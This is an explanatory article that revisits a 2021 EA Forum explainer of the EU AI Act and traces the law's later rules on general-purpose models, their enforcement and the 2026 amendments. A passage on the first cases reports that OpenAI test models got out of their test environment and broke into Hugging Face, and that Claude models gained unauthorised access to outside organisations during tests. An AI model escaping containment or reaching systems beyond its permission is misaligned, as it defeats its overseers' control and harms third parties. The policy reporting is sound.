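# "What is the EU AI Act and why should you care about it?" (MathiasKB, 2021): the arguments and how they held up

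## The 2021 post and the draft law it explained

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. It began as a draft that the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published on 21 April 2021. That draft, the *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), divided uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Companies and public bodies would have to give up unacceptable uses, meet a list of requirements for high-risk uses and tell people about the AI in limited-risk uses. Minimal-risk uses could continue much as before.

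Some months later, *What is the EU AI Act and why should you care about it?* (MathiasKB, 2021) explained the draft to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, and part of it works on catastrophic risks from AI. MathiasKB had noticed that the forum lacked an introduction to the Act, and thought that many people had missed the important parts because attention had gone to its broad definition of AI and its ban on manipulative systems. MathiasKB judged importance by the likely effect on transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The post was online by 1 October 2021, when a monthly round-up of EA news linked to it.

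The Act could still be amended at that point, and the post's closing appeal depends on this. The Commission writes the first text of an EU law. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then each work out amendments. Neither can pass the law alone, and a Parliament briefing on the draft, *Artificial intelligence act*, describes the two as being on an equal footing. Once both have a position, their negotiators and the Commission bargain over a single text in meetings called trilogues. For the Ai Act this stage took about eight months and ended in a deal on 8 December 2023, according to *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act*, a post by a member of the AI policy team at the funder Open Philanthropy. The EU formally adopted the Act on 13 June 2024, according to EU Monitor's *COM(2021)206* (2021). The Act is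 a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted of the draft. A reader who wanted different wording therefore had a little over two years to argue for it before the negotiators agreed on a text.

### What MathiasKB told readers

Most of the summary is about high-risk systems. The draft listed eight sensitive areas:

- biometric identification
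- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democracy

MathiasKB's examples were software that manages an electricity grid and software that decides whom to promote or fire. The Commission could later add new uses, but only within those eight areas.

Providers of such systems would have to write detailed technical documentation covering design choices, what the system optimises, third-party tools, training data, and foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It would also cover how humans can monitor and control the system. MathiasKB put two exclamation marks after a line in this part about built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override. Monitoring would continue after sale. MathiasKB summarised the rules as meaning that nobody could deploy AI in these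 areas without explicit approval, which would require, among other things, a working off-switch.

To enforce the rules, each country would have a supervisory authority that approved high-risk systems and monitored them afterwards. A European AI Board, run by the Commission, would oversee the national authorities and settle their disputes. The draft also banned social scoring by governments and AI that manipulates people subliminally. MathiasKB was lukewarm about the manipulation ban. Its vague wording left courts and standards bodies to work out what it covered, and on a less flattering reading it was there for show, because the Commission had struggled to name a banned use that was not already illegal. Chatbots had to be identified as AI, and people who published deepfakes or used emotion recognition had to disclose it. The Act did not cover military AI.

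MathiasKB then gave four reasons to care.

- European institutions would get practice at monitoring AI before anyone needed them to monitor transformative AI.
- Companies would find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to build a separate European product, as Microsoft had with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This is the Brussels Effect, and MathiasKB expected it to matter if AI improved gradually and to matter much less if it advanced in sudden jumps.
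- Later lawmakers, in Europe and elsewhere, would build on the Act's institutions and precedents.
- Once passed, the Act would probably see few major changes, although MathiasKB allowed that rapid, visible upheaval from AI could break that pattern.

The post also passed on four improvements that people in the EA community often suggested.

- Lawmakers should adjust definitions that assumed narrow, single-purpose AI, so that the Commission could regulate general systems. (They eventually wrote separate rules for general-purpose models.)
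- The AI Board should keep a database of AI accidents and near misses.
- The Board should also monitor AI that is not on the market for industrial accidents, as regulators do with chemicals.
- Conformity assessments, the checks on high-risk systems, should consider harm to society as a whole as well as harm to individuals.

MathiasKB closed by urging EA organisations to engage with the legislation. They usually hesitate to engage with policy, and MathiasKB thought they had good reason to, since "we barely know what good AI policy looks like". But the EU was going to legislate anyway, so the choice was to engage "now or never". In a single paragraph at the end, MathiasKB advised people who wanted to work on AI in the EU to look out for jobs at the Board and the national authorities.

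### Checking the summary against the draft

The full text of the proposal, COM(2021) 206, consists of the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* and the draft regulation. Much of the post's summary matches this text, including the eight areas, the military exemption and the limit on adding new uses. Four statements are wrong or too strong, and the post's argument relies to some degree on all four.

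The biggest error is about approval. A high-risk system needed a conformity assessment before it went on sale, and in seven of the eight high-risk areas, under Article 43, the provider did this assessment itself. The provider was the organisation that developed the system or had it developed. It would check the system against the requirements, sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark familiar from toys and electrical goods, and enter the system in a public EU database. In general, no official had to approve the system. Banks' credit-scoring systems were an exception because their assessment was part of ordinary banking supervision. Biometric identification was the only area with a real role for a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state designates to do such checks, and even there a provider that had applied official technical standards could choose to assess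 itself.

The European Commission defended this by saying that the field was moving fast and that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to build up. It kept the power to require outside assessment for the other seven areas later. The final law (European Union, 2024) keeps this arrangement, with internal checks for the same seven areas. MathiasKB's list leaves out the high-risk systems that normally needed outside assessment, which were AI safety components in products such as lifts, machinery and medical devices. Product-safety law already required third-party testing for these products.

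So the post described something like a licensing regime, while the draft was closer to self-certification with inspections afterwards. On paper, inspectors could get full access to training data, obtain source code on a reasoned request and order a system off the market. Fines for using a banned practice or breaking the rules on data quality ran up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Still, the correction weakens the argument about practice, because national authorities would learn the valuable skill of investigating systems already in use but would not routinely judge a system before its release. The Commission also estimated that each country would need only 1 to 25 full-time staff.

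The AI Board was also weaker than MathiasKB thought. Under Articles 56 to 58, it was an advisory body made up of the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The Commission settled disputes under Article 66. If France pulled a system from its market and Germany objected within three months, the Commission would consult France and the company, then decide within nine months of France's notification whether the measure was justified. *Proposal for AI Act* (Gross, 2021), a slide deck that the Commission presented to a Council working party that October, describes the same roles for the Board and the Commission.

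MathiasKB was more accurate in writing that the Commission would run the Board, since the Commission was to chair it, call its meetings and prepare its agenda. In a joint opinion of June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities objected that the Commission's "predominant role" conflicted with the need for a body free from political influence (EDPB and EDPS, 2021). The correction to the post places the main power with the Commission, so anyone hoping to shape how Europe handled a contested system should have focused on the Commission. The draft's budget annex set aside only five full-time staff to support the Board.

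The draft law covered AI that a company builds for its own use. MathiasKB reasoned that such systems would escape the checks, because the checks apply before a system is placed on the market and these systems never are. But the draft also covered "putting into service", which Article 3 defined to include supplying a system for the provider's own use. An employer that wrote its own software for ranking job applicants would have had the same duties as a company selling such software. Recital 37 supports this reading because it exempted small providers that build credit-scoring systems for their own use, an exemption they would not have needed if the draft had not covered own use.

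The worry behind the mistake was still valid for frontier research, though, which is probably the case EA readers cared about most. Whether a system counted as high-risk depended on its intended purpose. A laboratory that trained a powerful general model and used it only for its own research would have had no high-risk duties, because research was not a listed purpose. The proposal to have someone monitor AI outside the market therefore made sense in 2021, but more for frontier research than for in-house business software.

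The draft did contain something like an off-switch requirement, but the wording that MathiasKB quoted, about constraints that the system cannot override, comes from recital 48. Recitals are the explanatory preamble to an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they do not create duties on their own, and this one applied only "where appropriate". The binding rule, Article 14, required that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to intervene or interrupt it, with a stop button or a similar procedure, "as appropriate to the circumstances". The provider could build the measure into the system or leave the user to put it in place.

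That is a reasonable rule for a hiring tool that starts to malfunction, but it is a weaker precedent for an AI system that resists being switched off, because the language about a system overriding its own limits appeared only in the preamble, not in the article. The post listed this wording among the features that EA commentators praised most, so some of that praise was for a sentence with no independent legal force.

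The post also made a few less important errors. It said companies could use regulatory sandboxes, where they test new systems under an authority's supervision, to override the Act, but Article 53 described sandboxes as a way to comply with it. The draft banned government social scoring only where the scores led to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. A chatbot did not have to identify itself as a machine where that was obvious.

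### The comments

The post drew ten comments, mostly friendly. In one, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, announced a new website about the Act. The site's page *The AI Act* (Uuk, 2021) went up on 27 August 2021, and its newsletter now has more than 40,000 subscribers. Later forum posts on European AI policy linked to MathiasKB's explainer, including one from January 2022 on whether people should work in the EU on the governance of advanced AI. Those links are decent evidence that the post became a reference within the community, but not that it reached anyone drafting amendments.

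One reader asked in what sense the AI Board, or any other body, would monitor AI progress as a whole, as the post then claimed. MathiasKB conceded that the line should have referred to progress in Europe, and that even this might be misleading. The wording is now "possibly broader monitoring". But MathiasKB still thought the Board had an implicit mandate for such monitoring, because one of its tasks was to contribute to analysis of "emerging issues", and that it would have the necessary information. Providers would have to tell the Board immediately if a compliant system still posed a risk, and national authorities would regularly report their findings to it.

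Article 56 of the European Commission's draft gave the Board the mandate, but the draft mostly did not provide for the flow of information to it. Providers would report risks to national authorities, which would send their market surveillance results to the Commission. The Board was sure to receive only annual reports on the sandboxes and figures on the authorities' staff and money. It could discuss trends in AI, but it would have depended on the Commission to learn about most of them.

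Another commenter was surprised to find the Center for Data Innovation in a list of responses from "EA and EA Adjacent" organisations, and called it a lobbying group for big technology companies. MathiasKB replied that the response's author knew EA and argued well, and that a very different set of concerns benefited the post, which was already biased by its choice of focus. In the same reply, MathiasKB criticised the Center's widely cited estimate that the Act would cost €31 billion, saying that a flaw in the method raised the figure, although other, conservative assumptions lowered it.

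The only real objection to the post's argument was brief and came from a reader who thought the Act was probably good on the whole. The reader pointed out that founding institutions early has drawbacks as well as benefits, because the institutions may grow rigid and inertia may lock in features chosen when people understood AI less well than they would later. MathiasKB did not answer the objection in the thread.

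## Rules for general-purpose AI, from a gap in the draft to enforcement

In *What is the EU AI Act and why should you care about it?*, MathiasKB wrote that "only minor changes" would fix the draft's assumption that AI is narrow, the first problem on the post's list of improvements. MathiasKB was right about the problem but underestimated the work needed to fix it. Lawmakers wrote a separate chapter with its own duties, enforcer and fines, and nearly dropped it in the last month of negotiations.

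The gap came from the draft's reliance on "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider described in the instructions and sales material. This works for software that ranks job applicants, but not as well for a language model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which could translate, answer questions and write simple programs. OpenAI did not offer GPT-3 for hiring, policing or any other listed use, so it would have had no high-risk duties. If a small Dutch firm then built an applicant-ranking tool on top of GPT-3, the firm would be the provider of a high-risk system and would have to document training data that it had never seen.

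### From Article 52a to the December 2023 deal

The Council made the first attempt at a fix in late 2021, when Slovenia, which then held its rotating presidency, circulated a compromise text with a new Article 52a on "general purpose AI systems". Selling such a system would not, by itself, bring it under the Act. Anyone who sold or used it for a high-risk purpose, or built it into a high-risk product, would count as the provider and take on the provider's duties. The same rules would apply to open-source systems. Article 52a would have written the gap into law, because the Dutch firm would still have all the duties and OpenAI none.

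MathiasKB told the forum about the article on 9 December 2021 and called it "a double-edged sword". On its own, the change weakened the Act, because companies could avoid conformity assessments for the systems that most needed them. But once the law had a category for general systems, lawmakers could impose duties on those systems without burdening every low-risk product, which is roughly what they did two years later.

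The commenters disagreed about whether the exemption was bad. One leaned in favour of it because rules written for high-risk products would be wrong for general AI, and having no rules yet left room for better ones later. Another thought blanket duties would achieve little because companies would just write in their terms that a system was not intended for high-risk uses. This commenter wanted to influence developers mainly through rules for their customers. If carmakers have to use cleaner steel, steelmakers change how they make it. Similarly, a company that has to explain how its essay-grading software works will need a general model that allows it to. A third commenter noted that the definition covered ordinary image recognition and translation, and did not expect the article to be more relevant to the alignment of advanced AI (getting it to pursue the goals people intend) than the rest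 of the Act.

In May 2022, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* went further and proposed covering general-purpose systems by default, because software spreads to new uses faster than the EU can pass laws. It defined these systems by their ability to do several different tasks. A program that finds signs of skin cancer has one intended purpose, one that finds both skin cancer and potholes has two, and a general-purpose system has many more, plus uses that nobody intended.

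Developers would have to fully meet the draft's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and meet its other requirements for high-risk systems as far as possible. They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, keep looking for new risks, and go through a conformity assessment with an outside body.

Much of the argument was about who could examine the models for flaws. A few developers, mostly American or Chinese, could examine their own, but the hundreds of firms building on those models could not, and a single flaw could spread to all their products. The Future of Life Institute took part of this argument from ALLAI, a responsible AI organisation, which had warned that the exemption could cut small European companies off from the best systems.

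The member states moved partway in this direction. The Council's position, adopted on 6 December 2022, applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, once the Commission had worked out the details in a later act. A developer could avoid these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in the instructions, provided it did so in good faith. The forum commenter had predicted this kind of disclaimer a year earlier.

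OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the Council's vote. Parliament was still working on its position, which went much further than the Council's. It wanted developers of "foundation models", its term for large models that others build on, to test them and reduce foreseeable risks however the models were eventually used. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Parliament adopted this position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*. A forum user who watched the debate was surprised by how many speakers brought up existential risk.

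In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* attributes much of the French position to Mistral, a Paris start-up whose head of EU relations, Cédric O, was a former French minister for digital affairs with access to President Macron. Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, put similar pressure on the German government. The article is openly hostile to the industry, but both start-ups clearly had a stake in the outcome, since they built foundation models and would have had to comply with the rules.

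The deal of 8 December 2023 was a compromise that placed fairly light duties on all general-purpose models and heavy ones on only the most capable. An Open Philanthropy staff member, whose forum post explained the deal, thought that the heavy tier would at first cover only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini. The start-ups therefore avoided the heavy duties, at least for a while. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 with 85% in favour, as JURIST's *EU Parliament passes first-ever AI regulatory act* (2024) reported.

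### What the final rules require

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Providers that release a model openly can skip the first two, unless the model poses systemic risk.

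Article 51 determines which models belong to that group. The test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. That gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.2 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. It comes out at about 3.6 × 10^25, well over the line.

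Computation is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is, since better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. The Act allows for this by letting a provider argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and by letting the Commission designate a model below it as posing one.

Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

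These duties are very general, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. While independent experts were drafting it, lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared that the Commission would weaken the rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration, as Meyer (2025) reported. The Code came out in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always examine:

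- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, among others, had signed the code of practice by August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

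The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and take a model off the European market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed the high-risk rules but not the start of these enforcement powers. The Commission can now enforce rules that were missing from the 2021 draft, before the high-risk rules that took up most of MathiasKB's summary have begun to apply.

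### The first cases

The powers took effect just after two AI companies disclosed security incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that models it was testing had got out of their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials quoted in a wire report carried by Euronext said both companies had told the Commission before telling the public.

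The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a good source for the date, as a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI models. The 29 August date given in some accounts is too late, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers that week in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August.

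*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests. Many of the questions were about copyright and went to developers that had not published their training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. Developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about their Article 55 duties. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not responding.

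By October the Commission was asking about the break-ins themselves. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. On 9 October the Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel about models escaping control. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission is asking the two companies how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected, and what they have changed since. It also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

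*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. In early December, the Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. It has not yet fined anyone under these rules.

The Commission may be unable to fine anyone for these incidents, because both happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and Article 2 also exempts research and testing before release. The lawyer Zhang Ying explains in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that the duties depend on a model being placed on the market, and the models that escaped had not been. Lawyers in Europe raised the same doubt in October.

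People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This view has some support, since under Recital 114 providers should manage systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the European market. But a recital is only preamble and the exemption is in the articles, so the doubters seem to have the better reading for a model that is never released. The Commission's case would be stronger if the company later released the same model, or if the tests exposed a weakness in how it protects models already on sale.

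### How the four suggestions fared

The proposal to monitor for industrial accidents involving AI that is not on the market depends on the outcome of this dispute. The Hugging Face break-in was close to that kind of accident, and the first question was whether the law applied at all.

The post's suggestion on accident reporting has done better, but the rules leave out an important part of it, near misses. Providers must report serious incidents, which the Act defines by harm that has occurred, such as a death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Neither requires a report when a model gets out of its test environment and someone catches it before it does any damage. The post was right to include near misses, because they are more common than disasters and often have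 the same causes.

The post asked for the conformity assessments of high-risk systems to cover harm to society. Those assessments still centre on health, safety and fundamental rights, but lawmakers applied the idea to the most capable general-purpose models. Providers of these models must assess systemic risks, which are defined to include effects on "society as a whole".

| Suggestion in 2021 | Position in December 2026 | Result |
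|---|---|---|
| Let the Commission regulate general AI | A separate chapter of duties, enforceable since August 2026 | Adopted, with much more than minor changes |
| Have the AI Board keep a database of accidents and near misses | Providers report serious incidents to the AI Office; no duty to report near misses and no shared database | Partly adopted |
| Have the Board monitor AI that is not on the market | The Act exempts research and testing before release; the Commission is questioning two companies about incidents during tests | Undecided |
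| Consider societal harm in conformity assessments | Required for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but not in conformity assessments | Adopted elsewhere in the law |

### Who deserves the credit

Three of the four suggestions became law at least in part, and the EA community may deserve some of the credit. ChatGPT's release is the obvious alternative explanation, but it doesn't fit the dates perfectly, because lawmakers were already considering general-purpose AI. The text that ministers adopted in December 2022 covered such systems and was dated 25 November, five days before ChatGPT came out. The Future of Life Institute had published its proposals six months earlier, when several parliamentary committees were working on their own.

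ChatGPT probably explains why the rules became so much stronger. Under the Council's version, any developer could try to avoid the rules by using a disclaimer. Parliament's version, which came after millions of people had tried ChatGPT, did not allow this.

The Future of Life Institute has the best claim of any group with EA links to have influenced the Act. According to a Politico investigation retold by NEWS.am, the Institute shaped some of the Act's most contested parts, and Google and Microsoft were on the losing side. The investigation does not show what would have happened without the Institute. ALLAI also made the Institute's argument about small firms, and a politician with no interest in catastrophic risk could accept it.

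One commenter on the Open Philanthropy staff member's post about the December 2023 deal thought it had left out the public fight of the previous month. When France and Germany tried to remove foundation models from the Act, Spain led the governments that wanted to keep them in, and people such as Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, campaigned on the same side with open letters and opinion pieces. The commenter concluded that many people in AI policy should do more advocacy and less research, but admitted that the effect of any one campaign is hard to know. The staff member agreed that advocacy had mattered, but doubted that the people who had worked out the policies, or who worked in Brussels, should have spent their time campaigning publicly.

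Neither of them had evidence that could isolate the campaign's effect. Spain wanted a deal before its Council presidency ended at the end of December, and Parliament had voted for binding rules by a huge margin, so some rules for general-purpose models would probably have survived without EA's help.

EA is more likely to have influenced the heavier tier. According to the same post, people worried about catastrophic risk had hoped for extra rules above a computation threshold, including stronger cybersecurity and tests for dangerous capabilities, and Article 55 is close to what they wanted. But the idea also had other backers, since the Biden administration had set its own computation threshold, ten times higher, in an executive order that October.

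## Whether the law spreads abroad and stays as passed

The effect of these rules on transformative AI depends largely on companies outside Europe, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models. MathiasKB expected EU rules to reach them through the Brussels Effect. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described it in a 2012 paper as the EU's power to shape rules worldwide through the size of its market, without coercion or diplomacy.

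The Brussels effect can take two forms: companies apply EU rules worldwide, or other governments copy the rules into their own law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a forecast based on the Commission's draft, calls these the de facto and de jure effects and assesses them separately. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* expected the effect to be limited. It also reported that EU lawmakers, too, were counting on the effect and gave it as a reason to pass the Act quickly.

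### Five conditions and two kinds of take-off

In January 2022 MathiasKB published a follow-up on the first form, the behaviour of companies. It takes five conditions from Bradford's book and treats all of them as necessary:

- The EU wants to regulate.
- Its market is big enough for companies to bear the cost of complying.
- Its institutions have the capacity and the mandate to regulate.
- The companies and people under the rules cannot escape by moving elsewhere.
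- Companies cannot cheaply sell one version in Europe and another everywhere else.

MathiasKB checked these against two kinds of take-off, meaning the path AI progress takes towards transformative AI. In a slow take-off, private companies improve their products step by step and want European customers. In a fast one, governments and a few companies race for a prize that goes mostly to the winner, and AI development looks more like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

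| Condition | Slow take-off | Fast take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in regulating | Holds | Holds |
| Market size | Holds | Fails: winning the race is worth more than European sales |
| Regulatory capacity | Holds | Fails: member states block rules that hurt their interests, and the EU has little leverage over a race between other countries |
| Targets that cannot move away | Holds | Fails: companies leave, or lose to those that do |
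| Products that companies cannot cheaply split by region | Holds | Holds |

The failure over companies moving away is largely the same as the one over market size, because the Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, wherever they are based. A company that moves from Paris to San Francisco escapes it only by also giving up its European customers.

A commenter doubted that companies would be so averse to regulation. The commenter argued that as AI improved, executives and shareholders would worry more about controlling it and might welcome outside constraints on their own developers at a reasonable cost. They might even accept very high costs, and the commenter suggested nuclear energy as a comparison. MathiasKB agreed that the scenarios needed more nuance and that a fast take-off need not involve a winner-takes-all race. MathiasKB explained that the post had combined these factors to get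 two very distinct cases, and that a more thorough analysis would try all the combinations.

One of the combinations that the table leaves out has since occurred. AI progress has been very fast, but private companies lead it and sell to a mass market, in Europe as elsewhere. As a result, the argument from market size has mostly held. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell in the EU and have signed the Code of Practice. Meta withheld its first image-reading Llama models from European companies in 2024, but it objected mainly to data protection law.

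The two conditions that MathiasKB marked as safe in both scenarios are the ones that now look shaky: the EU's interest in regulating and the difficulty of splitting a product by region.

### Whether companies can split AI by region

To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had no economic reason to keep weaker systems for the rest of the world. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by a writer named Christoph that AI is different, because a company can train one model, sell it everywhere and give the full documentation only to its European customers. The model is the expensive part, so providing two levels of documentation costs little.

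Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, since the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda, whom Schwab and colleagues cite for the opposing view, thinks the Code of Practice already does. Its safety measures apply to the model, not the products built on it, so a signatory would need a separate model for each market to avoid following the Code worldwide.

They are probably both right, but about different duties. Developers can easily limit technical documentation for business customers to Europe. Security is harder to limit by region because a model stolen in the United States is the same as one stolen in Europe. Testing is also hard to split when the European and American models are identical. However, a developer could release a model in the United States first and meet the European requirements later, so the Act may do more to make companies examine their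 models than to delay releases elsewhere.

Researchers looking for signs of the Act in companies' public documents have found few. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) covers more than five million records on Hugging Face, of which slightly over 1,500 (about 3 in 10,000) explicitly mention the Act. Some developers used these mentions to claim compliance or pass responsibility to whoever used their model next. Others argued that the Act did not apply because their model was not general-purpose. But most Hugging Face uploads do not come from the handful of companies with heavy duties under the Act, and a company can follow a law without mentioning it.

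Privacy policies are also weaker evidence against the AI Act's spread abroad than they seem. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that providers still use the GDPR's terms, while only Mistral, a European company, explicitly refers to the AI Act, in a supplementary document. But the GDPR is a privacy law, so privacy policies naturally refer to it. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly concern other matters, and had applied for three months when the study appeared.

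The best evidence that the law affects companies abroad is still that American developers signed a voluntary code whose safety measures they can't easily confine to Europe. This also gives the commenter limited support. Large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time to adjust to them, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an overview by the public policy scholar Philip Haynes.

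### Few governments have copied it

The evidence on governments is clearer, and worse for MathiasKB's prediction. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models. Governments have adopted the term "general-purpose AI", which comes from the EU Act, more readily than the duties that go with it, and often define it only in guidance and strategy documents.

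CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* identifies Peru as the main imitator, with two AI laws based on the EU model, but cites analysts who doubt Peru has the oversight to enforce them. At the time, only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Kenya and Nigeria have since begun drafting duties for AI providers that are among the most demanding in Schwab and colleagues' sample, so the number of imitators could rise.

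South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and medicine, as the EU AI Act does. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines.

American states have passed binding rules, but these seem to draw more on the Biden administration's approach than on the EU Act. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, covers frontier models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. Its main legal categories, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterpart in the EU Act. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, describes the California and New York laws as broadly consistent with Biden's approach.

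The federal government now opposes that approach. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the administration kept pushing for light oversight, according to CEPA's *The Washington Effect*. The administration also resists international rules. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, still promised in autumn 2026 to keep seeking an agreement on AI security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The EU has also backed a call by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU would have less need to negotiate if the Brussels Effect were working well.

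Mok's explanation, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, is that the effect relies passively on foreign companies wanting access to the European market. It worked for online services when a few big companies dominated them and governments mostly left them alone. But with AI, the United States and China compete through subsidies and export controls, and many other countries want their own models, trained on their own languages. Anton Leicht, another critic whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, adds that this kind of regulation used to work partly because few people paid attention to it, which is no longer true of AI.

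Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, concludes that the Act's influence abroad fits "experimentalist governance" better than the Brussels effect. In that theory, governments try out different rules and revise them as they learn from one another. MathiasKB's post made a similar, more modest claim that lawmakers around the world would learn from the Act's successes and failures. Lawmakers don't have much to learn from yet, because the EU has postponed the largest part of the Act.

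### The Digital Omnibus

MathiasKB also thought the Act would probably see few major changes once it had passed, arguing that flagship EU laws such as the GDPR and REACH, which regulates chemicals, tend to go without major updates "even decades" after they pass. Neither law was that old in 2021, since REACH dated from 2006 and the GDPR from 2016. The GDPR may also stop being a good example, because the Commission has proposed changes to data protection law as well.

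The AI Act had been in force for less than two years when it was first revised. In late 2024, after a report by Mario Draghi on Europe's weak competitiveness, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in regulation. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The process took eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

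Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for AI safety components in products such as lifts start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delays to late technical standards and late preparations by national governments.

The part about standards is hard to dispute. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law, so companies had been waiting for the standards before finalising their systems. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

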